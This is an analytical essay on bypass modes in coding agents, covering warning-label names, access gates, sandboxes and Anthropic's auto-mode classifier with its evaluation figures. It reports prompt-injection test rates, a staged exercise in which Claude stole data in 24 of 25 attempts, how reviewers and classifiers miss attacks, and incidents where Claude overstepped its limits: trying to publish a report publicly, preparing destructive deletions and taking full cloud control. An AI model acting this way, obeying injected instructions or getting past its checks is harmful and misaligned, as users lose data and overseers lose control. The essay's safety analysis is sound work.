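People can also run into the danger without seeing the word that warns of it. In *Agentic Discovery of Soundness Bugs in Safe Rust Bindings* (2026), AI agents audited 19 Rust packages and confirmed 213 cases of undefined behaviour, in which a program may crash, corrupt data or otherwise behave unpredictably. In 191 of them, a programmer could trigger the fault without writing any unsafe code, because the code marked `unsafe` was inside the package. Similarly, a developer who runs a colleague's script called `fix-tests.sh` may start an agent in bypass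 mode without reading the word "dangerously".

### Putting the safe option first

The Python library `cryptography` combines a danger word with an easy alternative. Its documentation recommends ready-made recipes that need few decisions. The developers put the lower-level tools, which they consider easy to misuse, in a "hazardous materials" ("hazmat") layer. In the code itself, *Hazardous Materials* warns that the module is "full of land mines, dragons, and dinosaurs with laser guns".

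Wickert, Baumgärtner and colleagues (2021), in *Python Crypto Misuses in the Wild*, examined 155 popular Python projects that use encryption and found at least one possible mistake in 52 percent of them. Few of the mistakes involved choosing an insecure encryption mode with the `cryptography` library, which the researchers attribute to its documentation recommending a safe recipe called Fernet. But the library did not prevent another common mistake, writing a fixed encryption key into the program. A competing library, PyNaCl, makes the insecure modes impossible to choose.

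The pattern fits the idea that an easy safe option helps. It is weak evidence about the effect of the word "hazmat", because the projects that used the library got the word and the recipes together.

Gorski, Lo Iacono and colleagues (2018) ran a better test in *Developers Deserve Security Warnings, Too*. They asked Python developers to write code for an app that people would use to collect sensitive information in dangerous places. The two tasks were to encrypt some text and to create and store an encryption key. The researchers randomly assigned each developer either an ordinary encryption library or a modified version that displayed a red warning when the developer ran working but insecure code.

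The warning named the weak method and the line of code that used it. It also explained the consequence, for example that someone might be able to read the data, and gave secure code to use instead. Developers could ignore the warning or turn it off.

The final analysis covered 53 people. The warning appeared in 11 cases, and in 8 of them the developer made the code secure. With the ordinary library there were 22 cases that would have triggered the warning, and only 1 ended with secure code. The odds of a secure result were 56 times as high with the warning:

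odds ratio = (8 / 3) ÷ (1 / 21) = 56

The true effect could be much smaller, because there were so few cases. More people also dropped out of the group with the modified library (90 of 115, against 34 of 62), but only five of those 90 had seen a warning. If those five are counted as failures, 8 of 16 results are still secure.

This experiment is probably the most relevant to describing a bypass mode, because it measured what developers did after reading a warning about their own code. But Gorski and colleagues tested only one design, so we can't tell how much of the effect came from the red text, the explanation or the replacement code. Following the warning's advice was also easy, often requiring only a change of encryption method, while a developer who gives up bypass mode may have to answer prompts for hours.

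### Names that reviewers can find

A danger word can be useful even if it deters nobody. React's *Design Principles* explains that the team prefers long, distinctive names for features that people should use sparingly, because programmers can search for them in a large codebase. It gives `dangerouslySetInnerHTML` as an example of a name that is "hard to miss in a code review".

Programs can find such names too. *noDangerouslySetInnerHtml (JavaScript)* describes a rule in Biome, a tool that checks code for problems. The rule is on by default and reports any use of React's `dangerouslySetInnerHTML` option as an error, so nobody has to remember to look for it.

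A company could do the same for coding agents by searching its scripts for `--dangerously-skip-permissions`. It would also have to search for `bypassPermissions`, Claude Code's other name for the mode, and for every alias its developers had created, and each extra name would make it easier to miss one.

A search program would find `--skip-permissions` just as easily as `--dangerously-skip-permissions`. The danger word is for human reviewers, who may never have used Claude Code and might otherwise mistake the option for a routine setting. React presents this benefit as design experience rather than a measured result, but it seems plausible, and adding the word has little downside.

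A trial that counted only how many people switched the mode on would miss this benefit. Suppose 250 of 1,000 developers used the mode under each name, but the danger word led reviewers to stop ten scripts from running it on a company server. The trial would find that the label had about zero effect on use.

### How "dangerously" became "YOLO"

Users and companies have often replaced the danger word with a joke. Docker's *YOLO Mode* (2026) describes the phrase as the community's nickname for running an agent with every action approved in advance, and reports that the mode appeared first in Cursor and then in Claude Code. Docker sells sandboxes for coding agents, so it has a commercial interest in the subject. The nickname has since become an official name or option in several coding agents.

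Cursor has moved towards plainer names. Docker lists Cursor's bypass mode as "auto-run", and Cursor's documentation uses "Run Everything" for the setting with no checks. Both names describe what the agent does without mentioning a risk. "Auto-run" is vaguer, since it could also describe an agent that runs only safe commands automatically. There are no public figures on whether use changed with the name, and any such figures would be hard to interpret because agents were improving at the same time.

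In *Living dangerously with Claude*, the programmer Willison (2025) called `--dangerously-skip-permissions` "a bit of a mouthful" and used "its better name", YOLO mode, for the rest of a talk to Claude Code enthusiasts. The audience cheered when he said he would explain why they should always use the mode, but not when he said he would explain why they should never use it. The cheer is weak evidence that some people enjoy the mode's reputation. But he also described leaving the agent to solve a problem while he had breakfast, so they may have been cheering the mode's convenience.

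Willison said the option has a "scary name" because it really is dangerous, and advised people to use it in a sandbox. He objected only to the name's length, which is a practical problem for any long warning. People will shorten a tiresome name in conversation, so beginners will hear about "YOLO mode" before they see "dangerously". If there is an official `--yolo` option, they may never see the longer name.

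In *--dangerously-skip-permissions is the only safe mode*, Fisher, an engineer at the software company Granola, rejects the warning itself by comparing two imaginary colleagues. Bob reads permission prompts because his computer holds passwords he wouldn't trust the agent with, and sooner or later he will approve something harmful. Alice skips the prompts, so she has to limit what the agent can reach. Fisher therefore considers Alice's mode safer.

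The argument is right that a limit on access keeps working when a person reading prompts would get tired. But the bypass mode doesn't require anyone to prepare as Alice does. Claude Code will start in this mode on an ordinary laptop account, with access to all the user's passwords. Bob could also restrict the agent's access and keep the prompts. Alice is safe because of her preparation, which a developer who reads only Fisher's title might skip.

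### Is "dangerously" accurate?

In July 2026, the company Trajectory Labs tested how often prompt injection worked against Claude Code and Codex. Anthropic commissioned the tests. The testers wrote 72 scenarios in which an agent came across hidden instructions, and ran each one ten times. An attack counted as successful if it would have caused irreversible harm outside the test, such as fraud or the theft of private data.

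| Tool and model | All checks off | Automated reviewer on |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with Anthropic's latest models | 0.09% | 0% |
| Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol | 19.03% | 5.83% |

The automated reviewers are Claude Code's auto mode and Codex's Auto-review. The Claude figures cover Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5. If each of the three models faced all 720 attempts, 0.09 percent means that two of 2,160 attempts succeeded. With GPT-5.6 Sol on full access, 137 of 720 attempts succeeded, a rate about 200 times as high.

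In these tests, the Claude models were safer in a mode called "dangerously" than GPT-5.6 Sol was in one called "Auto-review". The danger word correctly marks the riskier mode within each product, but users can't rely on it to compare products.

The gap may differ in practice. The testers had tuned the attacks against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7. Both agents used a browser connection made by Trajectory Labs, so the tests left out the safeguards in each company's own browser extension. OpenAI also released a new version of Auto-review shortly before Anthropic published the results. The tests covered only 72 scenarios, so even with no successes, attacks could still work at least sometimes in up to about 4 percent of similar scenarios (the upper end of a 95 percent confidence interval).

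The risk also depends on what the agent reads:

expected successful attacks = attacks the agent reads × share that succeed

At the rates above, an agent that read 100 malicious pages in a year would fall for about 0.1 attacks with the Claude models and 19 with GPT-5.6 Sol. An agent that worked only on its owner's code and read nothing from strangers would fall for none with any of these models. Anthropic also reports that OpenAI's models were more vulnerable when they used a browser through screenshots than when they received text.

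The damage a successful attack does depends on the agent's environment. An attacker can steal data only if the agent has access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send information out, a combination Willison calls the "lethal trifecta". Cutting off the network therefore prevents the theft even if the agent obeys the attacker, although Willison says controlling network access is much harder than controlling access to files.

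No single word in an option's name can reflect all this, because the company chooses the name before it knows which model, task or computer the user will have. During the React debate, one maintainer thought React should attach "dangerous" to the HTML a programmer supplies, not to the option that displays it. The equivalent for a coding agent would be to put the warning on the exposed password or the open network connection.

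The tests also covered only prompt injection. An agent can do serious damage when nobody is attacking it, as three incidents inside Anthropic illustrate:

- After failing to upload a report to an internal drive, Claude tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site.
- During a long session, it tried to stop processes across about 2,000 groups of programs and prepared deletions that would have destroyed training jobs running on hundreds of specialised chips.
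- When someone asked it to set up read-only access to billing records, it chose a role with full control of the cloud account.

Auto mode's classifier stopped all three mistakes, but bypass mode has no such classifier. The 0.09 percent figure doesn't measure how often such mistakes happen. The reports that Zhong and colleagues collected suggest that these mistakes also happen outside Anthropic.

"Dangerously" is accurate because the mode can cause serious harm, although the user can do a great deal to prevent it. The word's vagueness has an advantage, because it covers the agent's own mistakes as well as attacks. But it doesn't help a developer decide whether to use the mode today, with this model and this project.

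### One mode, four labels

A company could name the same mode in at least four ways:

- danger word: `--dangerously-skip-permissions`
- joke: `--yolo`
- neutral: `--skip-permissions`
- stated consequence: `--skip-permissions-may-delete-files`

The table compares the other three with the neutral name, which would be the comparison group in an experiment. The predictions are inferences from research on other labels.

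| Theory | Danger word | Joke | Stated consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reactance: people resist pressure | Little change, since it isn't an order | No change | Little change, since it isn't an order |
| Inferred power: danger suggests strength | More use | Perhaps more use | Little change, since losing files sounds like a fault |
| Excitement | Slightly more use | More use | No change or less use |
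| Status: people want to be seen using it | More use where colleagues can see | More use where colleagues can see | Little change |
| Curiosity | More people try it once | More people try it once | Little change, since the name explains the harm |
| Deterrence: people avoid a harm they believe in | Slightly less use | No change | Less use |

The theories make conflicting predictions about whether a danger word increases or decreases use of the bypass mode. Its attraction and deterrent effects could largely cancel out, or both could be tiny. None of the theories gives a reason to expect a joke name to reduce use, and only a weak version of any of them would predict that stating the consequence increases it.

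The names also differ in ways the theories don't cover. `--yolo` is quick to type but doesn't describe what the mode turns off, so a beginner who copies it learns less than they would from any of the other names. The name that states the consequence is the longest, so it is the one users are most likely to replace with an alias.

The name is also incomplete. A developer with good backups may decide that deleted files don't matter and never think about stolen passwords. Listing more harms would make the name too long. Rust's developers face a similar problem with `unsafe`, which doesn't specify what could go wrong. *Annotating and Auditing the Safety Properties of Unsafe Rust* (Rao, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) proposes leaving the keyword alone and adding standard tags to each unsafe function's documentation, stating the conditions that make it safe to use. The tags apply to 96.1 percent of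 the public unsafe functions in Rust's standard library, so a fairly small vocabulary can evidently describe many hazards.

### A recommended wording

The same division would suit a bypass mode, with a short warning in the name and the details in the description. The best name is probably still `--dangerously-skip-permissions`, with no official joke alias. The name's effect on use is uncertain and likely to be small, so it can be chosen for its value to reviewers. Changing an established name would also break existing scripts and make old uses harder to find.

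The description should appear on the screen when the mode starts, because someone who copies a command may never open the documentation. On an unprotected laptop it could read:

> The agent will run commands without asking you. It can delete your files, publish your code or send your passwords to someone else. No sandbox was found. Auto mode has fewer prompts and still blocks many risky actions.

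Inside a container, the program should change the text to match:

> The agent will run commands without asking you. It is in a container and can't reach your other files. It can still send out anything in the container, including passwords.

The second message would be true only if the program had checked which folders and network connections the container could use. If the program can't determine this, it should report that, because a false assurance would be worse than a vague warning.

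Naming the harm and offering an alternative are the best-supported parts of this wording, mainly because of the sugary-drink experiments and Gorski's. However, naming harms didn't improve the banner on the flattering chatbot, and rewording Chrome's SSL warning barely changed adherence. A better description might therefore reduce use of the mode by a few percentage points at most, although it could do more to get people to use containers.

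Matching the text to the environment is a reasonable response to false alarms, and it should slow habituation because the message changes when the risk does. No experiment has tested this on a coding agent, and the argument against the joke is almost entirely theoretical.

A company should also test the wording on developers before releasing it. *Listen to Developers* (2020), a follow-up to Gorski's experiment, asked developers to help design new security warnings for programmers, noting that earlier ones relied on research about ordinary computer users and on experts' opinions. For a bypass mode, the testers should include people who don't write software for a living. A lawyer, for example, might understand "send your passwords to someone else" but not know what a container is.

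## How should access to a bypass mode be controlled?

A company should let bypass mode run only in environments where the agent can't do much damage, and offer a mode that rarely interrupts users everywhere else. This requires a gate that blocks bypass mode outside those environments, because a warning label can only recommend isolation. Makers of coding agents don't seem to have published data on how gates change the use of their bypass modes, so any ranking of gates is mostly inferred from documentation and the browser experiments.

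### What each gate costs, and whom it stops

The last two columns of this table are inferences.

| Gate | Cost to the user | Whom it should stop | Whom it probably won't stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start-up flag | Planning ahead, or restarting a session | Someone fed up with prompts halfway through a task | Someone who starts every session this way |
| Confirmation screen | A few seconds | Someone who pasted a command without knowing what it did | Someone who has already decided |
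| Typed phrase | A few seconds more, and some reading | Someone who clicks buttons without reading | Someone who trusts whoever told them to do it |
| Waiting period | Up to a day | Someone acting under pressure | Someone who can wait |
| Time limit | Repeating a step when the permission expires | Someone who forgot that the mode was on | Someone whose accident happens before it expires |
| Required sandbox | Minutes to an afternoon of setting up | Someone on an unprotected computer | Someone who puts valuable data in the sandbox |
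| Administrator's block | Losing the mode, even for safe uses | Everyone the organisation manages | Anyone outside the organisation |

Requiring a start-up flag for bypass mode matters most in the middle of a task. A developer who has just answered the fortieth prompt can't switch to bypass mode in a Claude Code session that began without the flag. They would have to end the session first, so they may pick auto mode instead. The flag does little to deter someone who uses it every time. It also adds bypass mode to the modes that Shift+Tab cycles through, just before auto mode. Someone trying to reach auto mode could stop one press too early, although the status bar shows which mode is on.

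Gates at start-up can also stop other people from switching the mode on. Claude Code ignores a bypass setting in a project's own settings files, so a stranger's project can't turn the mode on. Such protection works only if it takes effect before the program runs anything from the project. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes three vulnerabilities, since fixed, that let a project's code run before the user had agreed to trust the folder.

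A confirmation screen probably stops few people. When Chrome showed users a copy of Firefox's warning, nearly everyone who took the first step past it also took the second. A developer who types `--dangerously-skip-permissions` has already taken a similar first step before seeing Claude Code's confirmation dialog. Once accepted, the dialog normally doesn't appear again, so users at least don't get used to dismissing it.

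Google's Chrome browser makes people who seem to be beginners type a phrase before they can paste code into its developer console, where programmers can run code on the page they are viewing. Attackers persuade people to paste in code that takes over their accounts, for example by promising access to hidden features. According to Google's *What are self-XSS attacks?*, Chrome blocks the paste and shows a warning until the user types "allow pasting". The warning appears only if the user's profile has fewer than five commands in the console history, and it never returns once the user has typed the phrase.

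Google reasons that most developers know the risk and shouldn't have to slow down, while extra effort makes a beginner more likely to read the warning. It reports no measurements of whether this works. But showing a gate only to the people most at risk can make it much cheaper:

hours per accident prevented = (people who face the gate × hours each spends on it) / accidents prevented

Suppose 1,000 people each spend five minutes getting through a gate, and it prevents five accidents, four of them among the 200 beginners. The gate then takes up about 17 hours of people's time for each accident it prevents. If only the beginners have to go through it, that falls to about 4 hours. These numbers are invented, and the saving depends on identifying the people most likely to have accidents.

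In Chrome, counting the commands a user has run may identify vulnerable users well enough, because attacks that trick people into pasting code into the console work best on those who have never used it. Counting would work less well for a coding agent, because people can run hundreds of sessions without learning to read a shell command. Checking where the agent is running would be more useful than checking how often the user has run it.

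Android has a much slower process for people who want to install apps from developers whose identity Google hasn't verified. In *Android developer verification*, Forsythe (2026) explains that the user turns on developer mode, confirms that nobody is coaching them, restarts the phone and proves their identity. They then wait a day and prove it again. They can allow such apps for seven days or indefinitely, but they still see a warning before each installation. TechRepublic's *Google Tightens Android Sideloading* (2026) reports that Google began releasing this process in August.

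The restart and the wait suit the problem Google describes, in which a scammer stays on the phone and pressures someone to turn off protections. The restart ends the call, and the wait gives the person time to think or ask for help. Developers who switch on bypass mode are more often under deadline pressure. A day's wait would stop them from using the mode for today's work, but it would also stop a careful developer with a well-isolated container, so it seems too restrictive for a coding agent.

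Developers can be deceived too. In an internal exercise in February 2026, a researcher at Anthropic tricked an employee into giving Claude Code a request that looked like ordinary work but was meant to steal data. Claude carried out the theft in 24 of 25 attempts. Because the instructions came from the user, checking whether the agent was following the user's wishes would have revealed little. A confirmation screen probably wouldn't have helped either, because the employee believed the request was genuine. Limits on which files the agent could read and where it could send data would still have worked.

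The expiry date is the part of Android's process that is most useful for coding agents. Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, point out that each click on "always allow" widens an agent's permissions, and nothing narrows them again. Salerno and colleagues similarly advise designers not to treat repeated approvals as a stable preference, since the approvals may only reflect fatigue. If a bypass ends with the session, a choice made in a hurry won't still apply months later.

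Apart from a complete block, requiring a sandbox is the only gate in the table that limits the damage from a user's bad decision. At present, a sandbox is mostly recommended rather than required, since Claude Code will start bypass mode on an ordinary account without one.

### Reducing the wish to bypass

Access controls make bypass mode harder to reach but don't reduce its main attraction, which is freedom from prompts. A company can also make prompts less frequent in the ordinary modes. Claude Code's built-in sandbox does this by setting limits in advance. A sandboxed agent can read files and change those in the project, but has no network access by default. Because the operating system enforces these limits, Claude Code can run commands that stay within them without asking about each one.

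Anthropic reports that this sandbox reduced permission prompts by 84 percent. At that rate, the forum commenter who received 100 prompts an hour would receive 16. People might read those 16 more carefully, partly because they would see prompts less often and partly because each one would mean the agent was trying to go beyond its usual limits. But the figure doesn't measure whether accidents fell or whether people stopped using bypass mode.

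The sandbox needs limits on both files and the network, as Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) explains. An agent with free network access could send out the user's passwords, and one with free access to files could change the system in ways that let it escape the sandbox. Badly chosen limits are also dangerous. In July 2025, an agent from the company Replit deleted a production database, which Wang and colleagues attribute to settings that gave the agent access to live systems during a development task.

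Setting up a sandbox also takes work. On Linux, the user may have to install two packages, one to isolate files and one to route network traffic. Anthropic calls sandboxing safe but high-maintenance, because the user has to configure each new capability, and tasks that need the network or the rest of the computer break the isolation. A developer whose sandbox keeps blocking a necessary download again has a reason to bypass it.

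Wang and colleagues found this trade-off across the 21 agent products they examined. As of April 2026, 15 asked users to approve actions, 16 let them limit what the agent could reach, and 14 let them write rules. None of these methods combined strong protection with little effort. They also found no product that automatically checked an agent's actions against the user's intentions, which is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's introduction of auto mode in March.

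### How auto mode reviews an action

Suppose the developer with the failing login test works in auto mode. Anthropic describes a fixed order of checks:

1. Claude Code applies the developer's own rules. If they have allowed `npm test`, the tests run. Claude Code sets aside rules that would let the agent run any code, such as one allowing every Python command.
2. The agent can read files and edit those in the project without review. Sensitive files, such as Claude Code's own settings, are an exception, and the first attempt to read something outside the project brings up a prompt.
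3. Nearly everything else goes to the classifier, including most shell commands and web requests.
4. If the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to continue.
5. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, auto mode pauses and permission prompts return. If the developer approves the action in the prompt, auto mode resumes.

The classifier works in two stages, as Anthropic described in March. The first gives a quick yes or no and tends to block in unclear cases. If it flags an action, the second stage reasons through the same information before deciding. Most actions pass the first stage, so the slower second stage is seldom needed.

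Anthropic tested both stages on three sets of actions. The 10,000 ordinary actions came from its own employees' work. The 52 overreaching actions also came from real sessions, where Claude had tried to do something dangerous that the employee hadn't authorised. The 1,000 attempts to leak data were synthetic.

| Result | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary actions wrongly blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
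| Overreaching actions missed | 6.6% | 17% |
| Attempts to leak data missed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes about 95 percent of the false alarms but lets through about three times as many dangerous actions. Anthropic accepted this tradeoff because it wanted auto mode to replace `--dangerously-skip-permissions` without bringing back the interruptions. People might return to bypass mode if the classifier blocked one harmless action in 12.

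Because the sample included only 52 overreaching actions, the true miss rate could be from about 9 to 30 percent. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to the action. For example, someone who asks Claude to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) hasn't necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the shared history of the code. These misses support Wang and colleagues' argument that requests are often too vague for a model to work out what the user has authorised.

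Wang and colleagues also object that an attacker who can trick the agent may be able to trick the model checking it. Anthropic tries to prevent this by giving the classifier the user's messages and most of the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations or the contents of web pages and files the agent has read. Hidden instructions in a web page therefore can't reach the classifier directly, and the agent can't persuade it to approve an action. A separate check scans incoming material for signs of an attack.

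According to the current documentation, if the developer writes "don't push" during a session, the classifier treats that as a reason to block any attempt to publish the code. But the instruction can disappear when Claude Code shortens a long conversation, so a written rule is more reliable. By default, the classifier stops Claude from starting another agent with `--dangerously-skip-permissions`, which closes a loophole like the one OpenAI found in a Codex settings file.

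### Does the classifier do better than people?

For its largest comparison, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company. They worked on coding tasks in an environment built for the study, and knew they were being evaluated but not what was being measured. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. The testers blocked 143 of these commands (13.6 percent), while the classifier blocked 937 of them (89 percent).

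Anthropic also reports how often the two disagreed, which is enough to reconstruct the full result:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

Requiring approval from both the classifier and a tester would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than the classifier alone. The testers were less helpful on the commands the classifier missed, catching 5 percent of them, compared with 15 percent of those it blocked. A person who saw only a few difficult requests might do better than these testers, who answered a long series of mostly routine ones.

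The classifier's rate stayed the same throughout a session, while the testers' rate fell from about 17 to 5 percent. Approval fatigue may not explain the whole drop, because people who got through 50 prompts may have been quicker to click from the start.

Anthropic designed the study, sells the product, and benefits if users let Claude work for longer. The testers had nothing of their own at stake. The commands were clearly dangerous, whereas the 52 overreaching actions came from real work and often involved some apparent permission. This may partly explain why the classifier missed 11 percent of the commands but 17 percent of the overreaching actions, although Anthropic also changed the classifier between the two tests. The gap between 13.6 and 89 percent is so large that the classifier would probably still catch more than a tired user, but the study doesn't show that it would catch more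 than a careful one.

Similarly, Anthropic calls auto mode a substantial improvement for someone who uses `--dangerously-skip-permissions`, but "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully approves every action. It also advises people to keep manually reviewing risky changes to important systems.

Data from real sessions is harder to interpret. Anthropic examined sessions from May and June that its safety systems had flagged. A model judged that 6.3 percent of the manually approved ones contained serious harm the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4 percent of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. The percentages also leave out sessions that nobody flagged. If the systems flagged 1 percent of manual sessions and 3 percent of auto mode sessions, the rates among all sessions would be:

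manual: 1% × 6.3% = 6.3 per 10,000

auto mode: 3% × 2.4% = 7.2 per 10,000

The flagging rates here are invented, but they show that auto mode could look safer among flagged sessions without being safer overall. Anthropic also didn't report the figure for bypass mode, the most important comparison for someone deciding whether to give that mode up.

At the software company Gusto, about 10 percent of sessions since mid-May included at least one block. Anthropic considers this evidence that the classifier is working, but false alarms alone could produce that figure. If the classifier wrongly blocks 0.4 percent of harmless actions, a session with 26 harmless actions has about a 10 percent chance (1 − 0.996^26) of at least one false alarm.

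The safety company Apollo Research also found weaknesses in auto mode by attacking it with artificial examples of harmful behaviour. Anthropic used some of these examples to improve the classifier, and its miss rate on the attacks fell from 12 to 7 percent. The improved classifier also caught about half of the previously missed attacks that Apollo had kept secret, so the improvement extended beyond the examples Anthropic had seen.

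### Has auto mode reduced the use of bypass mode?

Better detection doesn't show that fewer people choose bypass mode, and there seem to be no public figures on its use since auto mode became the default in August 2026.

A few users describe switching to auto mode. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) quotes Chad Kunsman, an engineer at Gusto, who wanted the speed of bypass mode without the risk of an attack. He calls auto mode "the better choice than bypass permissions and far faster than permission prompts". At Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, engineers hated the prompts, but the company considered bypassing them too dangerous to allow. One Nuro engineer, Kai Zhou, had started building his own automatic reviewer before Anthropic released auto mode. These accounts fit the idea that people mainly wanted to escape the prompts, but Anthropic chose them for a promotional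 article.

Vorwerck also reports that Claude now works nine times longer between interruptions than under the previous default, which removes much of the reason to bypass the checks. However, the new default has the least effect on people who had already made bypass mode their default, because Claude Code keeps their setting and asks them at most once whether they want to change it.

Anthropic could estimate the effect of the default from its own records, because it didn't switch everyone at once. Enterprise customers and people using Claude through cloud providers got the new default later. Suppose bypass mode's share of sessions fell from 25 to 18 percent in the groups that switched in August, and from 15 to 14 percent in those still waiting. The estimated effect would be:

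(18 − 25) − (14 − 15) = −6 percentage points

These shares are invented. The method assumes that bypass use would have changed by the same amount in both groups without the new default. This is uncertain because large companies have their own rules. The method would also measure only the effect of making auto mode the default, because people in both groups could already choose it.

### Gates for novices

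Beginners should start in auto mode with the sandbox on, and the program should refuse to start bypass mode unless it detects a sandbox. Anthropic takes a stricter approach in Claude Cowork, its agent for office work. It argues that people without technical training shouldn't have to judge shell commands and need a boundary that is always on. Cowork therefore runs the agent's code in a virtual machine, a simulated computer that can access only the folders the user has selected, and keeps the user's passwords outside it.

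This protects beginners even if they approve everything, as many people in Yan's experiment did when the assistant asked to read private messages. It doesn't protect the selected folder, so the program should also save a copy of files before the agent changes them. A strict boundary can also cause inconvenient failures. In an early version of Cowork, any problem starting the virtual machine made the whole product unusable, until Anthropic moved part of the agent outside the virtual machine.

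Requiring users to type a phrase to turn on bypass mode would add little if the program already required a sandbox. Without that requirement, it would be a simple extra check for people who had pasted a command from a tutorial, especially if they had to type a consequence such as "can delete my files" instead of "yes". Nobody has tested this on a coding agent.

### Gates for experts

Experts who run the agent in a properly isolated container should need only the start-up flag to enable bypass mode. They are already doing what Anthropic and OpenAI recommend, and more obstacles would make the safe setup less attractive than the unsafe one.

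Experts sometimes have a good reason to work outside a sandbox, for example when they want the agent to repair the computer's settings. The program could allow this for one session at a time, after showing a screen that lists the missing protections. Google lets people past Chrome's malware warnings partly because a determined user might otherwise turn off the protection altogether. Developers facing an absolute ban could do the same or switch tools, though the ban would be safer for those who obeyed it.

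Auto mode should be the easier choice at every step. It should come before bypass mode in any list and be the most prominent button on the screen that offers bypass mode, because Chrome's SSL warning deterred far more people when its design promoted the safe option. The experts Vorwerck quotes vary their supervision with the task. Kunsman checks each action himself when he works on live systems, and Zhou returns to manual review when Claude comments on colleagues' code.

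### Controls for organisations

An organisation should block bypass mode on ordinary laptops and provide containers where people can use it. Claude Code lets administrators disable the mode through centrally managed settings. A technical block is better than a written rule, which is easier to ignore. Experiments by Laurin and colleagues suggest that a written rule may also cause more resentment.

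If an organisation blocks the mode without offering a replacement, more people could write very broad permission rules, which nearly half of Claude Code's active command-line users already had. Making auto mode the organisation's default would help, since it ignores such rules. Garner Health did this for all 550 employees. Its platform engineering manager, Evan Magnussen, also configured auto mode not to approve messages to other people on his behalf.

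Some work should keep stricter settings. In organisations that have applied Anthropic's configuration for HIPAA, the American law on the privacy of health information, new sessions start in Manual mode by default. This seems sensible for confidential records, though the study of testers suggests that manual approval will protect them only if prompts are rare enough for people to read. Administrators should combine manual approval with firm limits on which files and network addresses the agent can reach.

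Organisations also need records of what the agents do. When Anthropic put Cowork in a virtual machine, companies' security software could no longer monitor what happened inside. Administrators can now export logs afterwards, but this doesn't let them watch an attack as it happens. The logs should cover permission rules as well as actions, so that organisations can check whether people responded to the block by moving to containers or by giving the agent broad permissions on their laptops.
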